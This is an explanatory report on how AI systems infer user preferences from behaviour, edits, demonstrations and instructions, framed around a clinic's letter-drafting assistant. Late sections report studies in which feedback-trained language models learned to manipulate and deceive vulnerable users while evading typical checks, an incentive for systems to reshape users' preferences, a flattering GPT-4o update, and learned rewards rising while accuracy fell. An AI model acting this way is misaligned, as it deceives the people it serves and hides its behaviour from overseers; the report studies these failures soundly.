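Social media companies learn from behaviour on a huge scale, using software that predicts which posts a user will like, reply to or linger over and shows her those first. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts in each of 806 users' ranked feeds and the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users whether they wanted to see more posts like each one.

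The ranked posts scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones, and the political posts in the ranked feed scored 0.18 lower. The ranked posts also expressed more anger and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

Ranking by stated preference also had a drawback. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same twenty or so posts by what each user said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it showed fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents was about as common as before. Users might have welcomed polite posts from opponents, but the twenty or so posts may have included few of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than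 Twitter users in general.

Some actions reflect people's values much better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They measured how closely the values each person claimed to hold matched the values that posts expressed, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (identical order).

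| Evidence | Match with stated values |
|---|---|
| Posts from accounts the user follows | 0.30 |
| Values the ranked feed promotes | −0.15 |
| Reposts | 0.41 for Democrats, 0.28 for Republicans |
| Likes | 0.25 for Democrats, 0.22 for Republicans |
| Replies | −0.07 for Democrats, 0.06 for Republicans |

People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. They suggest that Democrats argue with posts they dislike and the software then shows them more posts like those. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, and the figures for reposts, likes and replies come from only 149 people. In a second study, the match between the feed and people's values was slightly positive for Republicans and again negative for Democrats.

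### A model of users who can't stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that a company could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users' happiness. The paper begins with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might refill the bowl, although the guest hopes the host will take it away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

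In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. With probability p, a post appeals to her impulsive side and she moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, her reflective side decides whether to leave. Her reflective side gets an average value v from each post until she has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that she is still interested. Each post also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. On average, if she visits at all,

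posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The parts with q cover the posts she wanted to see, and the parts with p cover those she went on viewing after she had had enough. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Feed | p | q | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
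| Hard to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder to stop | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | about 0 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of ten posts, but one has doubled the user's benefit and the other has reduced it to zero. A company that measures only the length of sessions can't tell them apart. If it makes the last feed any harder to stop, the user's reflective side will expect a loss and the user will stay away. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then fall to zero.

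Engagement can also mislead when people aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching when one short video would have answered her question. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide if no content is very hard to stop consuming and all of it has roughly the same value per item.

A system that learns from clicks is misspecified here if it assumes that every click reflects a considered wish. That assumption sets p to zero, and more clicks won't correct the error, though a small survey might. Suppose users say they wanted to view five posts on average, but they viewed nine. The extra four equal p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8. The company could also ask people how satisfied they were after short and long sessions. If satisfaction rises with length, it can put more trust in its click data, which are far more plentiful than survey answers,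 for that kind of content.

Kleinberg and colleagues offer a theory and don't measure p for real users. They also assume that the reflective side's preferences are the person's actual ones. That seems sensible for potato chips, but Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone can't supply this kind of normative assumption. Someone who tells a survey that she should read more serious news may be describing how she would like others to see her.

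### Deciding which evidence to trust

The clinic will face the same question if its assistant drafts letters and clinicians approve them with one click. A 95% approval rate could mean that the drafts are good or that the clinicians are tired. A quick, habitual click is weak evidence, much like a reply on X. A clinician who spends three minutes rewriting a paragraph provides stronger evidence, because she could have just approved the draft.

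The same goes for a family doctor who waits ten minutes on the phone to ask why the clinic stopped a medicine. She almost certainly needs that information, whatever she ticked on a form. Her waiting is even stronger evidence if she understands that the stakes are high, because she then has a reason to choose carefully.

Effort can also prevent people from doing what they want, and Li notes that people's surroundings can stop them from acting on their values. If patients say they want to read their letters but seldom open them online, they may have forgotten their passwords or find the print too small. In that case the survey answer deserves more weight than the log, at least until the clinic has tried sending the letters on paper. When nobody has received a kind of letter yet, there is no behaviour to observe, and people's answers are partly guesses. A trial with twenty patients using the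 new letter at home would test those guesses.

When a clinician's words and actions still conflict, the clinic can show her the pattern and ask whether she endorses it. If she is alarmed to learn that she omits the blood-thinner warning on Fridays, the assistant should restore the warning. If phone records confirm that a nurse calls those patients on Saturdays, the clinician's behaviour was a better guide than the written standard.

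The assistant can't ask the doctor about every edit, because the questions take up her time. Even her considered answer may not settle what the assistant should do. Gabriel points out that people can be informed and rational and still want things that harm themselves or others. If the doctor still prefers abbreviations after thinking it over, she has told the assistant what she wants, but her patients will still have to read them.

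## How well do language models learn from demonstrations and records of work?

Companies that train chatbots already learn from people's choices on a large scale, mostly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, to these choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting version. When fitting the reward model, developers usually assume that people's choices follow the noisily rational model, with β included in the scores.

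Whether RLHF is a kind of IRL depends on the definition. Under a broad definition, IRL infers a reward function from any behaviour, including picking an answer, so RLHF counts and IRL is a standard part of building a chatbot. A narrower definition requires demonstrations, which excludes RLHF because someone who compares two answers has not done the task herself. IRL is then mainly a research topic. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write that RLHF can be viewed as IRL, but their table of problem settings lists the two separately.

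Demonstrations and comparisons also provide different information. Most people find it easier to choose between two letters than to write one, so comparisons take less work to collect. But if a doctor compares two letters that both leave out the reason for stopping a medicine, her choice can't show that she wanted the reason there, while a letter she wrote herself would include it.

Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model so that preferred answers become more likely and rejected ones less likely. The reward is then implicit in how far the model has moved:

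implied reward = α × log(probability after training / probability before) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given request, and α sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If training makes one letter four times as likely and another half as likely, the first letter's implied reward is higher by α × ln 8, or about 2.1α. Nobody has to write this reward down, which makes it harder to distinguish imitation from IRL.

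### Learning from expert answers

Developers usually train models on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to predict each next word of an expert's answer. This is behaviour cloning applied to text. The model trains only on text that the expert wrote, so after it makes a mistake, it is in a situation that no demonstration covers, and further mistakes become more likely.

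Sun and van der Schaar cite a theorem about how fast such mistakes can accumulate. If a copier errs on a share ε of steps in situations the expert visited, the best guaranteed limit on its total mistakes over T steps grows with T²ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, that limit is 100 mistakes, so it doesn't rule out an error at every step. If the expert also corrects the copier's own attempts, the limit grows with Tε, which is one mistake in this example.

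IRL trains the model on its own attempts, scored by the inferred reward, though it usually has no expert to correct each one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a learned reward lets a model depart from the demonstrations while still following their intent. IRL also needs to know what each action leads to. This is usually difficult, but when the task is writing, adding a given word always produces the same longer text. The effects of the text on its reader, such as what a patient does after reading a letter, remain hard to predict.

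*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to copy demonstrations, is a special case of an inverse reinforcement learning method called inverse Q-learning. A model trained with SFT therefore also contains an implicit reward for each piece of text. Li, Vu and colleagues extracted that reward and used it to train the model further, which consistently improved its results over SFT alone in tests of following instructions.

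Most new IRL methods for language models learn a reward by training a critic against the model. The model answers questions that experts have already answered, the critic learns to tell the two sets of answers apart, and the model trains to score well with the critic. These steps repeat, and the critic has to find subtler differences as the model improves.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies this idea to tasks where no program can check the answer. In its method, RARO, one language model acts as both writer and critic. The writer reasons about a question and answers it. The critic then compares that answer with the expert's and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one, while the writer earns 1 when the critic mistakes the writer's answer for the expert's.

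Letting the critic declare a tie keeps the contest stable once the writer is nearly as good as the expert. In one setting, the critic scored 0.55 for a tie. Guessing between two equally good answers scores 0.5 on average, so the critic does better to declare a tie unless it has more than a 55% chance of choosing correctly. When Cai and colleagues removed ties, their smallest model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 41.3% to 38.6%.

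The experiments compared RARO with SFT and, where possible, with reinforcement learning that used an answer checker. In Countdown, the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a broad collection of maths problems. For poetry, GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the expert's. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Task | Model size | SFT | RARO | Training with a checker |
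|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy | 1.5 | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 1.5 | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 7 | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the expert | 7 | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not possible |

RARO beat copying the demonstrations on every task, but training with a program that checks answers worked even better on tasks where such a program existed. The poetry result matters most for vague tasks, because nobody can write a program that checks a poem. It is also the weakest evidence, because no people judged the poems and GPT-5 still chose the expert's poem over RARO's about three times in four.

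A critic can also learn the wrong lesson. If every expert letter has the clinic's address at the top, the critic can spot the expert's work without reading any further. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this in a method called R-AIRL. Its critic learns from good and bad examples of reasoning, and both sets mix the expert's writing with the model's:

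- The good examples are the expert's reasoning and any reasoning by the model that reaches the expert's final answer.
- The bad examples are reasoning by the model that reaches a different answer, and copies of the expert's reasoning with errors added.

The critic estimates the probability D that a piece of reasoning belongs with the good examples, and the reward is log(D / (1 − D)). The reward is about 2.2 when D is 90%, 0 when it is 50%, and about −2.2 when it is 10%. The model trains on this reward much as it would on rubric scores, but the critic also retrains on each new set of attempts.

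Fanconi and colleagues tested three small models on school arithmetic (GSM8K), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and clinical questions (MedReason). The table shows the share of questions the models answered correctly on the first try. The critic in R-AIRL scored only the end of the reasoning in one version and every token (a word or part of a word) in another.

| Test | Model | SFT | R-AIRL, end only | R-AIRL, every token |
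|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 38.4% |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 64.6% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 89.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 43.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 37.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 55.1% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 66.5% |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 75.1% |
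| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

Scoring only the end of each answer beat SFT in seven of the nine cases, and SFT did better in the other two, both with Llama. The three gains in arithmetic are large, but the other four are under two points, and each figure has a margin of error of about two points. More detailed rewards often did worse because the critic's mistakes on single tokens misled the model. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not, much as rubric scores can rise while answers get worse.

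The learned reward could also help choose among answers and find errors. Using it to pick one of a model's 16 attempts gave higher accuracy than picking at random in 26 of 27 comparisons. The largest gain, 17.4 points, went to the model that R-AIRL had damaged most, but that model still scored well below SFT. To test whether the reward could locate errors, Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operation in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the Llama critic, the drop came within one token of the change 66% of the time, against about 12% by chance.

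These tests don't show that the method would work for discharge letters. R-AIRL sorts the model's attempts by whether they match the expert's answer, but two good letters about the same patient would almost never match. Also, language models rather than human experts wrote the demonstrations for MMLU-Pro and MedReason, though doctors checked the medical ones. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested open-ended tasks.

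A clinic might get more from a reward that people can read. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) learn a reward over a small set of features of the whole response, using a simple critic that separates demonstrations from the model's own answers. They report improvements both with and without prior supervised fine-tuning. They also trained a single model to adapt its answers to different audiences, which a clinic needs when patients and family doctors want different letters. However, the reward can only reflect the features in the set, as in the earliest inverse reinforcement learning methods.

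### Vague tasks in Minecraft

Researchers tested learning from demonstrations on deliberately vague tasks in BASALT, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021 and 2022. Teams built agents for the video game Minecraft that had to find a cave, build a waterfall and photograph it, pen up animals in a village, and build a house that suited the village. The organisers described each task in a short paragraph and supplied recordings of people doing it, but no reward function. Judges watched videos of two agents at a time and chose the one that did the task better. A rating system turned these choices into scores, which are comparable only within a year.

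| Year and place | Main method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, first | Hand-written rules and imitation | 0.67 |
| 2021, second | IRL | 0.61 |
| 2021, third | Imitation | 0.55 |
| 2021, organisers' baseline | Behaviour cloning | −0.21 |
| 2022, first | Hand-written rules, trained detectors and imitation | 0.73 |
| 2022, second | Copying from the most similar recorded moment | 0.13 |
| 2022, third | Improved behaviour cloning | 0.06 |
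| 2022, organisers' baseline | Behaviour cloning | −0.32 |
| 2022, ninth | IRL-based imitation with human comparisons | −0.36 |
| 2022, two expert players | None | 2.43 and 2.17 |

IRL came close to winning the first BASALT competition. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the runner-up used IQ-Learn, a form of inverse Q-learning, with much the same set-up for all four tasks and little task-specific knowledge. The winners trained part of their system on about 82,000 labelled images and wrote rules for whatever it couldn't learn. Their lead came entirely from the waterfall task, and the IRL agent did better on the other three.

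The third-placed team had planned to use a reward model. To save time, they replaced human judgements with automatic labels that always ranked a person's clip above an agent's and a later clip above an earlier one. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training with it brought no visible improvement, so the team submitted an agent trained by imitation alone. It is easy to tell a person's play from an agent's in Minecraft, and a reward model can do so without learning what makes a waterfall scenic.

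None of the top three entries in the 2022 contest used IRL. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes how the winners split each task into searching for a target and then acting on it. A trained model controlled movement, detectors looked for animals or a good spot for a fence, and a script chose what to do next. The IRL-based entry scored just below the baseline, although the judges of research quality gave it a prize. Each finalist had four days of computing and at most ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks, which may have hurt the more complicated methods. The agents are now old, so the contest is weak evidence about what IRL could do with a current model. It does show that when people could write down part of what a task required, methods that did so were hard to outperform.

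### Learning what one person wants

Developers collect thousands of comparisons for RLHF, far more than a single doctor could provide. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method designed to learn from fewer than ten examples. DITTO assumes that whatever the person wrote is better than whatever the model writes, so seven letters, each paired with ten of the model's attempts, give 70 comparisons. It adds some comparisons between versions of the model, assuming that later versions are better, and trains on all of them with DPO.

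The team first tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 writers, using seven examples from each. GPT-4 judged which of two texts sounded more like the writer. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods, about 12 points more than SFT. The team then recruited 16 people, many of them doctoral students used to prompting language models. Each supplied four example emails and judged new ones without knowing which method had produced them.

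| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| SFT on the examples | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with the person's own instructions | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

The model learned more from four examples than these people managed to explain in their own prompts. DITTO and SFT ran on a small model, Mistral 7B, and all the models are now old. A current model might learn more from the same examples in its prompt.

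DITTO lies between imitation and IRL. Shaikh and colleagues derive it from a problem in which a system learns a reward and a policy together, but the reward stays implicit, so nobody can inspect it. DITTO also has no model of the person's mistakes. If the clinician was tired when writing one of the seven letters and left out the warning about blood thinners, DITTO still ranks that letter above any the model could write, including one with the warning.

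Edits are easier to collect than examples, because people correct drafts anyway. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents a general approach to learning from these edits, called PRELUDE, and a specific method, called CIPHER. When a user changes a draft substantially, a language model writes a short explanation of the preference behind the changes, such as a liking for bullet points. CIPHER stores the explanation with the document. For the next document, it retrieves the explanations from the most similar past cases, combines them and adds the result to the prompt.

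CIPHER produces a plain-language description of the user's preferences, which the user can read and correct. The method has no reward function and no explicit model of how a person turns preferences into edits, so it isn't IRL in either sense. The language model fills in the missing assumptions from its general knowledge.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER mainly on a user simulated by GPT-4. The simulated user had hidden preferences that depended on the type of document, and it edited 200 drafts in each run. The team counted how many tokens it added, deleted or replaced.

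| Method | Edits to emails | Edits to summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 31,103 | 48,269 |
| One preference for all documents, learned early | 24,562 | 65,218 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 8,391 | 32,974 |
| System told the true preferences | 1,851 | 6,573 |

Applying one preference everywhere made the summaries worse than learning no preference. A clinic would have the same problem if its assistant learned from letters about sprained ankles to write briefly, and then wrote briefly about heart failure.

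Fewer edits don't prove that a system has understood the user. On emails, the version of CIPHER that needed the fewest edits wrote descriptions that best matched the right type of document only 36% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The other three versions scored higher on this measure but needed more edits, although results varied a lot between runs. The checks with real people were small. Three people were asked to edit 20 of CIPHER's summaries and left 60% unchanged, but the team had told them which preference to apply.

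Newer work uses edits to train the model itself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies three ways to learn from the same edit. A system can learn to imitate the final text. It can treat the final text as preferred to the draft, as in RLHF. Or it can learn to reduce the amount of editing its drafts receive. The third method would give a perfect score to an unedited draft even if a clinician had approved it without reading it.

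*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can watch everything a person does on a computer. It reads emails or screenshots and writes statements about the user, each with a confidence score. After processing a wedding invitation, it might score "the user is invited" at 100% and "the user needs a suit" at 40%. As evidence arrives, it looks up related statements and revises them. Like CIPHER, it describes the person in words and does not infer a reward function.

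In the first test, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% of the statements accurate, including all those with the highest confidence. The team evaluated the confidence scores with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The system scored 0.17, hardly better than the 0.18 it would have got by giving every statement a 76% chance, so apart from the most confident statements, the confidence scores added little.

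In the second test, an assistant called Gumbo helped five people over five days, using such a model based on screenshots of their work. They judged 79% of the statements accurate, but the Brier score rose to 0.28, mostly because the system was underconfident. The participants rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Gumbo had recorded that one participant enjoyed planning his own travel, and it offered ideas for his honeymoon without trying to plan the trip. If he had asked for help with the honeymoon, he probably would not have said to leave the planning to him.

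One participant in the email test had received a phishing message, and the system wrongly recorded its subject as something she cared about, with fairly high confidence. It had treated what appeared in her inbox as evidence of her interests. A clinic's assistant could make the same mistake with a drug company's advertisements.

A newer system aims to predict what the person will do rather than produce the descriptions. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded a month of phone use by 20 people, which came to 1,800 hours and more than 360,000 actions. Their model, LongNAP, takes recent activity, searches its notes on similar moments and predicts the next few actions. A language model then compares the prediction with what the person actually did and scores it from 0 to 1, and this score is the reward in training.

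About 17% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, and 26% of its most confident ones did. On average it scored 39% higher than the best prompted model and 79% higher than SFT. These are real gains on a hard problem, since a person could do thousands of different things next. But this reward measures how well the model predicts the user's actions, not how good the outcome is for the user. In one of the team's examples, someone snoozes an alarm three times and the model predicts a fourth. The prediction may well be right, but an assistant that acted on it by snoozing the alarm could make the person miss a train. LongNAP is therefore closer to imitation than to IRL, and it has the difficulty Christiano described, that even a perfect prediction of someone's actions doesn't show which of them are mistakes.

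### When the system changes what it is learning

Once these systems start to help, they partly shape the preferences they infer from a person's behaviour, although their methods all treat those preferences as independent of the system. For example, two tools adapt to users' reactions to their own suggestions. The research agent in *Deep Personalization* (2026) monitors screenshots, typing and clicks, and takes into account whether the user accepted, dismissed or ignored its last few suggestions. *Promptile* (2026), which suggests pieces of past prompts, gives priority to versions the user has repeatedly rewritten and lowers the priority of pieces the user often rejects.

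An assistant's draft works like a preselected template, which busy clinicians often leave in place, except that the assistant chooses the default. If its first drafts omit the table of test results, a clinician with no firm view will mostly leave it out, and the assistant will infer that she dislikes tables. It will infer the opposite if the first drafts include the table, and more letters will make it more confident in either case. Even careful studies can mix the model's style with the person's. Participants in the DITTO study could start their examples from GPT-4's drafts. On average they changed a little under half of the text, and DITTO treated the rest as their own style.

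People may also share more with a system after using it. Two of Gumbo's five users wanted to keep it after the study and thought about how to give it more data, despite early worries about privacy. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues point out that sharing can reinforce itself, because each improvement in the system gives people a reason to reveal more.

Influence can be helpful. Gumbo detected that one user had been putting off a podcast his adviser had recommended, and wrote him an outline of how the podcast related to his work. He thought the connections were "total garbage", but the outline got him to listen, and he then worked on the topic for hours. A system with only a record of his activity might infer that he had wanted the outline.

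Carroll, Foote and colleagues showed in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that a system built on the assumption that preferences are fixed can have an incentive to change them. If a doctor comes to like short letters after a year of short drafts, the assistant scores better by her new standard, and changing her standard may be easier than meeting the old one. The team compared eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change. Each either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or made the system too cautious to be useful.

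Williams, Carroll and colleagues then showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training can produce such influence. Language models trained to earn positive feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else properly, so a check on typical conversations would have missed the problem. Extra safety training and filtering by another model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

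A milder version of the problem reached real users through an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 and later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this reward had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users had liked many of the flattering answers, so a more accurate model of their ratings would not have fixed the problem.

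A clinic can reduce the risk by saving letters from before the assistant arrived and asking clinicians to write one in twenty new letters without a draft. If the new letters written without a draft still include the table and the assisted ones don't, the drafts are probably responsible. If the table disappears from both, the clinicians may have changed their minds or got used to the assistant's style, and the clinic can't tell which from the letters alone.

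## How can evidence from several sources be combined?

When the letters alone can't show whether clinicians have changed their minds, the clinic can look at other evidence, such as a survey of patients, the guidance it has adopted, or what the manager said when she set the task. A deleted paragraph is an action, a survey answer is a tick in a box, and an instruction is a sentence, so the assistant has to express them all in the same terms before it can weigh one against another.

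### Treating every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every signal as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it as one. To interpret a signal, a system needs a *choice set*, which contains everything the person could have done instead, and a *grounding*, which translates each option into something the reward function can score. For example, a robot's reward function scores paths through a room, so it can't directly score a sentence or the press of a button.

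Suppose someone switches off a moving robot. She chose between pressing the button, which stops the robot where it is, and doing nothing, which would have let it continue on its planned path. Her choice is therefore a comparison between two paths, from which the robot can infer that the rest of its plan had a low reward. That inference should also affect its plans for tomorrow. The same approach works for the clinic.

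| Signal | What else she could have done | What the assistant compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two drafts | Pick the other | The two drafts |
| Writes a letter herself | Write any other letter | Her letter and all the others |
| Corrects a draft | Make a different correction | The letters that each correction would produce |
| Stops the assistant halfway | Let it finish | The half-finished job and the finished one |
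| Gives an instruction | Give a different one | The letters that fit each instruction |
| Marks a draft as bad | Mark it as good | The draft and the letter she expected |

The last row reflects experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner based on how its performance compared with what they expected. A thumbs-down from a demanding doctor may therefore mean only that the draft was worse than usual.

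The noisily rational model then gives a likelihood for each signal, with a separate β for each kind. If the signals are independent once the goal is fixed, the system can multiply the likelihoods:

P(all signals | goal) = P(signal 1 | goal) × P(signal 2 | goal) × …

Jeon and colleagues illustrated this with a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table, using 1,371 possible sets of weights. A designer first wrote a reward function that worked in two layouts, but many sets of weights fitted it equally well, and some would have brought the arm too close to the person in other layouts. The designer then improved one of the robot's paths and compared two others. Every remaining set of weights led to the right path in all four layouts. In this constructed example, the designer never made a mistake.

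The choice set, meaning the options a person was choosing between, is often the weakest part of the inference. When a doctor compares two drafts, her options are clear, but when she edits a letter, the assistant has to guess which other edits she considered. If it guesses wrong, it can mistake a forced choice for a preference.

### Reading an instruction as evidence

A system can also treat an instruction as evidence about a goal rather than a complete statement of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for reward functions that designers write for robots. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on the terrain she expects. The robot later comes across lava, which she never considered, and drives into it because her reward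 function doesn't give lava a sensible score.

Their solution is to ask which true goals would have led Alice to write what she wrote, given the situations she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in those situations)

Alice was thinking of places without lava. A true goal that penalises lava and one that ignores it would lead to the same behaviour there, so both fit her reward function equally well. The robot should therefore be confident about dirt and grass, but not about lava.

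Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The original map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new maps were 5% lava. Their robot sampled reward functions that fitted Alice's and planned for the worst of them. It avoided lava far better than a robot that took her reward function literally, even when it had no lava sensor and received only raw measurements of the terrain. Both robots did worse when Alice based her reward on a classifier that sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake some of the lava for the target. The other robot faced a harder inference, because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels with a weighted sum of the raw measurements, and also work out how uncertain those weights were. A drawback of planning for the worst is that the robot would also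 avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

Suppose the clinic manager writes "keep it to one page" while looking at letters about sprained ankles. She might mean a strict one-page limit, or she might just want padding left out. Both readings produce the same letter for a sprained ankle but different letters for a patient with heart failure and eleven medicines, and her instruction can't show which she meant. An assistant that knows which letters she was looking at can tell which patients her rule is reliable for.

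The words a person didn't use are also evidence. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. By the same reasoning, a manager who asks for "better" letters, when "shorter" would have been just as easy to say, probably wants more than brevity. This is weak evidence, since she may not have thought about her choice of words.

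### What existing letters reveal

A room or a folder of documents reflects the preferences of the people who use it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Nobody has told the robot to protect the vase. But if Alice, who uses the room, didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the intact vase suggests that she wants it to stay intact.

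Their method is a form of IRL in which the system sees only the result of someone's behaviour. For each possible goal, it considers every past that could have led to the present state:

P(present state | goal) = sum of P(past | goal) over every past that ends in this state

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), a plainer account of the work, explains that the method relies on effort. Few goals would lead to an intact vase, because keeping one intact takes care, whereas a vase gets dusty under almost any goal, so the dust reveals very little about what people want.

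The team combined the inferred reward with an incomplete instruction and compared this method with two simpler ones in small simulated worlds. The table shows whether the robot did what Alice wanted when it knew where she had started.

| Task | Follow the instruction only | Also penalise any change | Also infer goals from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room without breaking a vase | No | Yes | Yes |
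| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | No | No | Yes |
| Pick apples, with no instruction | No | No | Yes |
| Put a battery in the train, with no instruction to do so | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | No | Yes | No |

The rule against change failed with the toy train because the robot broke the train to stop it moving. In the apple task, the robot inferred the job from two apples in a basket, which could be there only if Alice had picked them.

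The method failed in the last task because Alice would never have walked near that vase, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it. The robot succeeded when the team didn't tell it where Alice had started, because it then considered pasts in which she had walked by the vase. The robot also needs a good estimate of how long she has been active. Picking two apples in a few minutes suggests that she wants apples, but picking two in a whole day suggests that she hardly cares about them.

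An assistant could learn from the clinic's files in the same way. If every letter has a table of test results, with units and normal ranges lined up by hand, somebody thought the table was worth the effort. An out-of-date fax number at the bottom shows only that nobody removed it. If the clinic has never had a blind patient, the assistant can't tell from its letters whether staff would want to provide large print or a recording.

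Existing documents tend to be evidence for leaving things as they are, while people usually give instructions because they want a change. A robot that learns from a messy bedroom won't infer that its owner wants the room tidy, even if she has just asked it to clean. Shah and colleagues added the rewards from the two sources, using a weight that they tuned. They suggest that future systems could separate what a person was trying to do from what she wanted to leave undisturbed. The clinic's old letters are good evidence that the manager wants to keep the file format and the medical accuracy, but poor evidence about length, which may have been one of her complaints.

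### Working through one edit

This example uses invented numbers to combine evidence from reading, an edit and a survey. After reading the clinic's guidance, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.2 to "shorter", 0.5 to "plainer" and 0.3 to "fuller". A clinician then deletes a paragraph about a heart scan. She could instead have rewritten it in plain words or added the results. The reward for each option depends on her goal.

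| Goal | Delete | Rewrite plainly | Add results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Plainer | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fuller | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With β = 1, the probability that she would delete the paragraph if she wanted shorter letters is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 0.67

It is 0.24 if she wants plainer letters and 0.09 if she wants fuller ones. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.133, 0.122 and 0.027, and dividing each by their sum gives the second row of the next table. The other rows change one thing at a time.

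| Evidence | Shorter | Plainer | Fuller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Reading and one edit, β = 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
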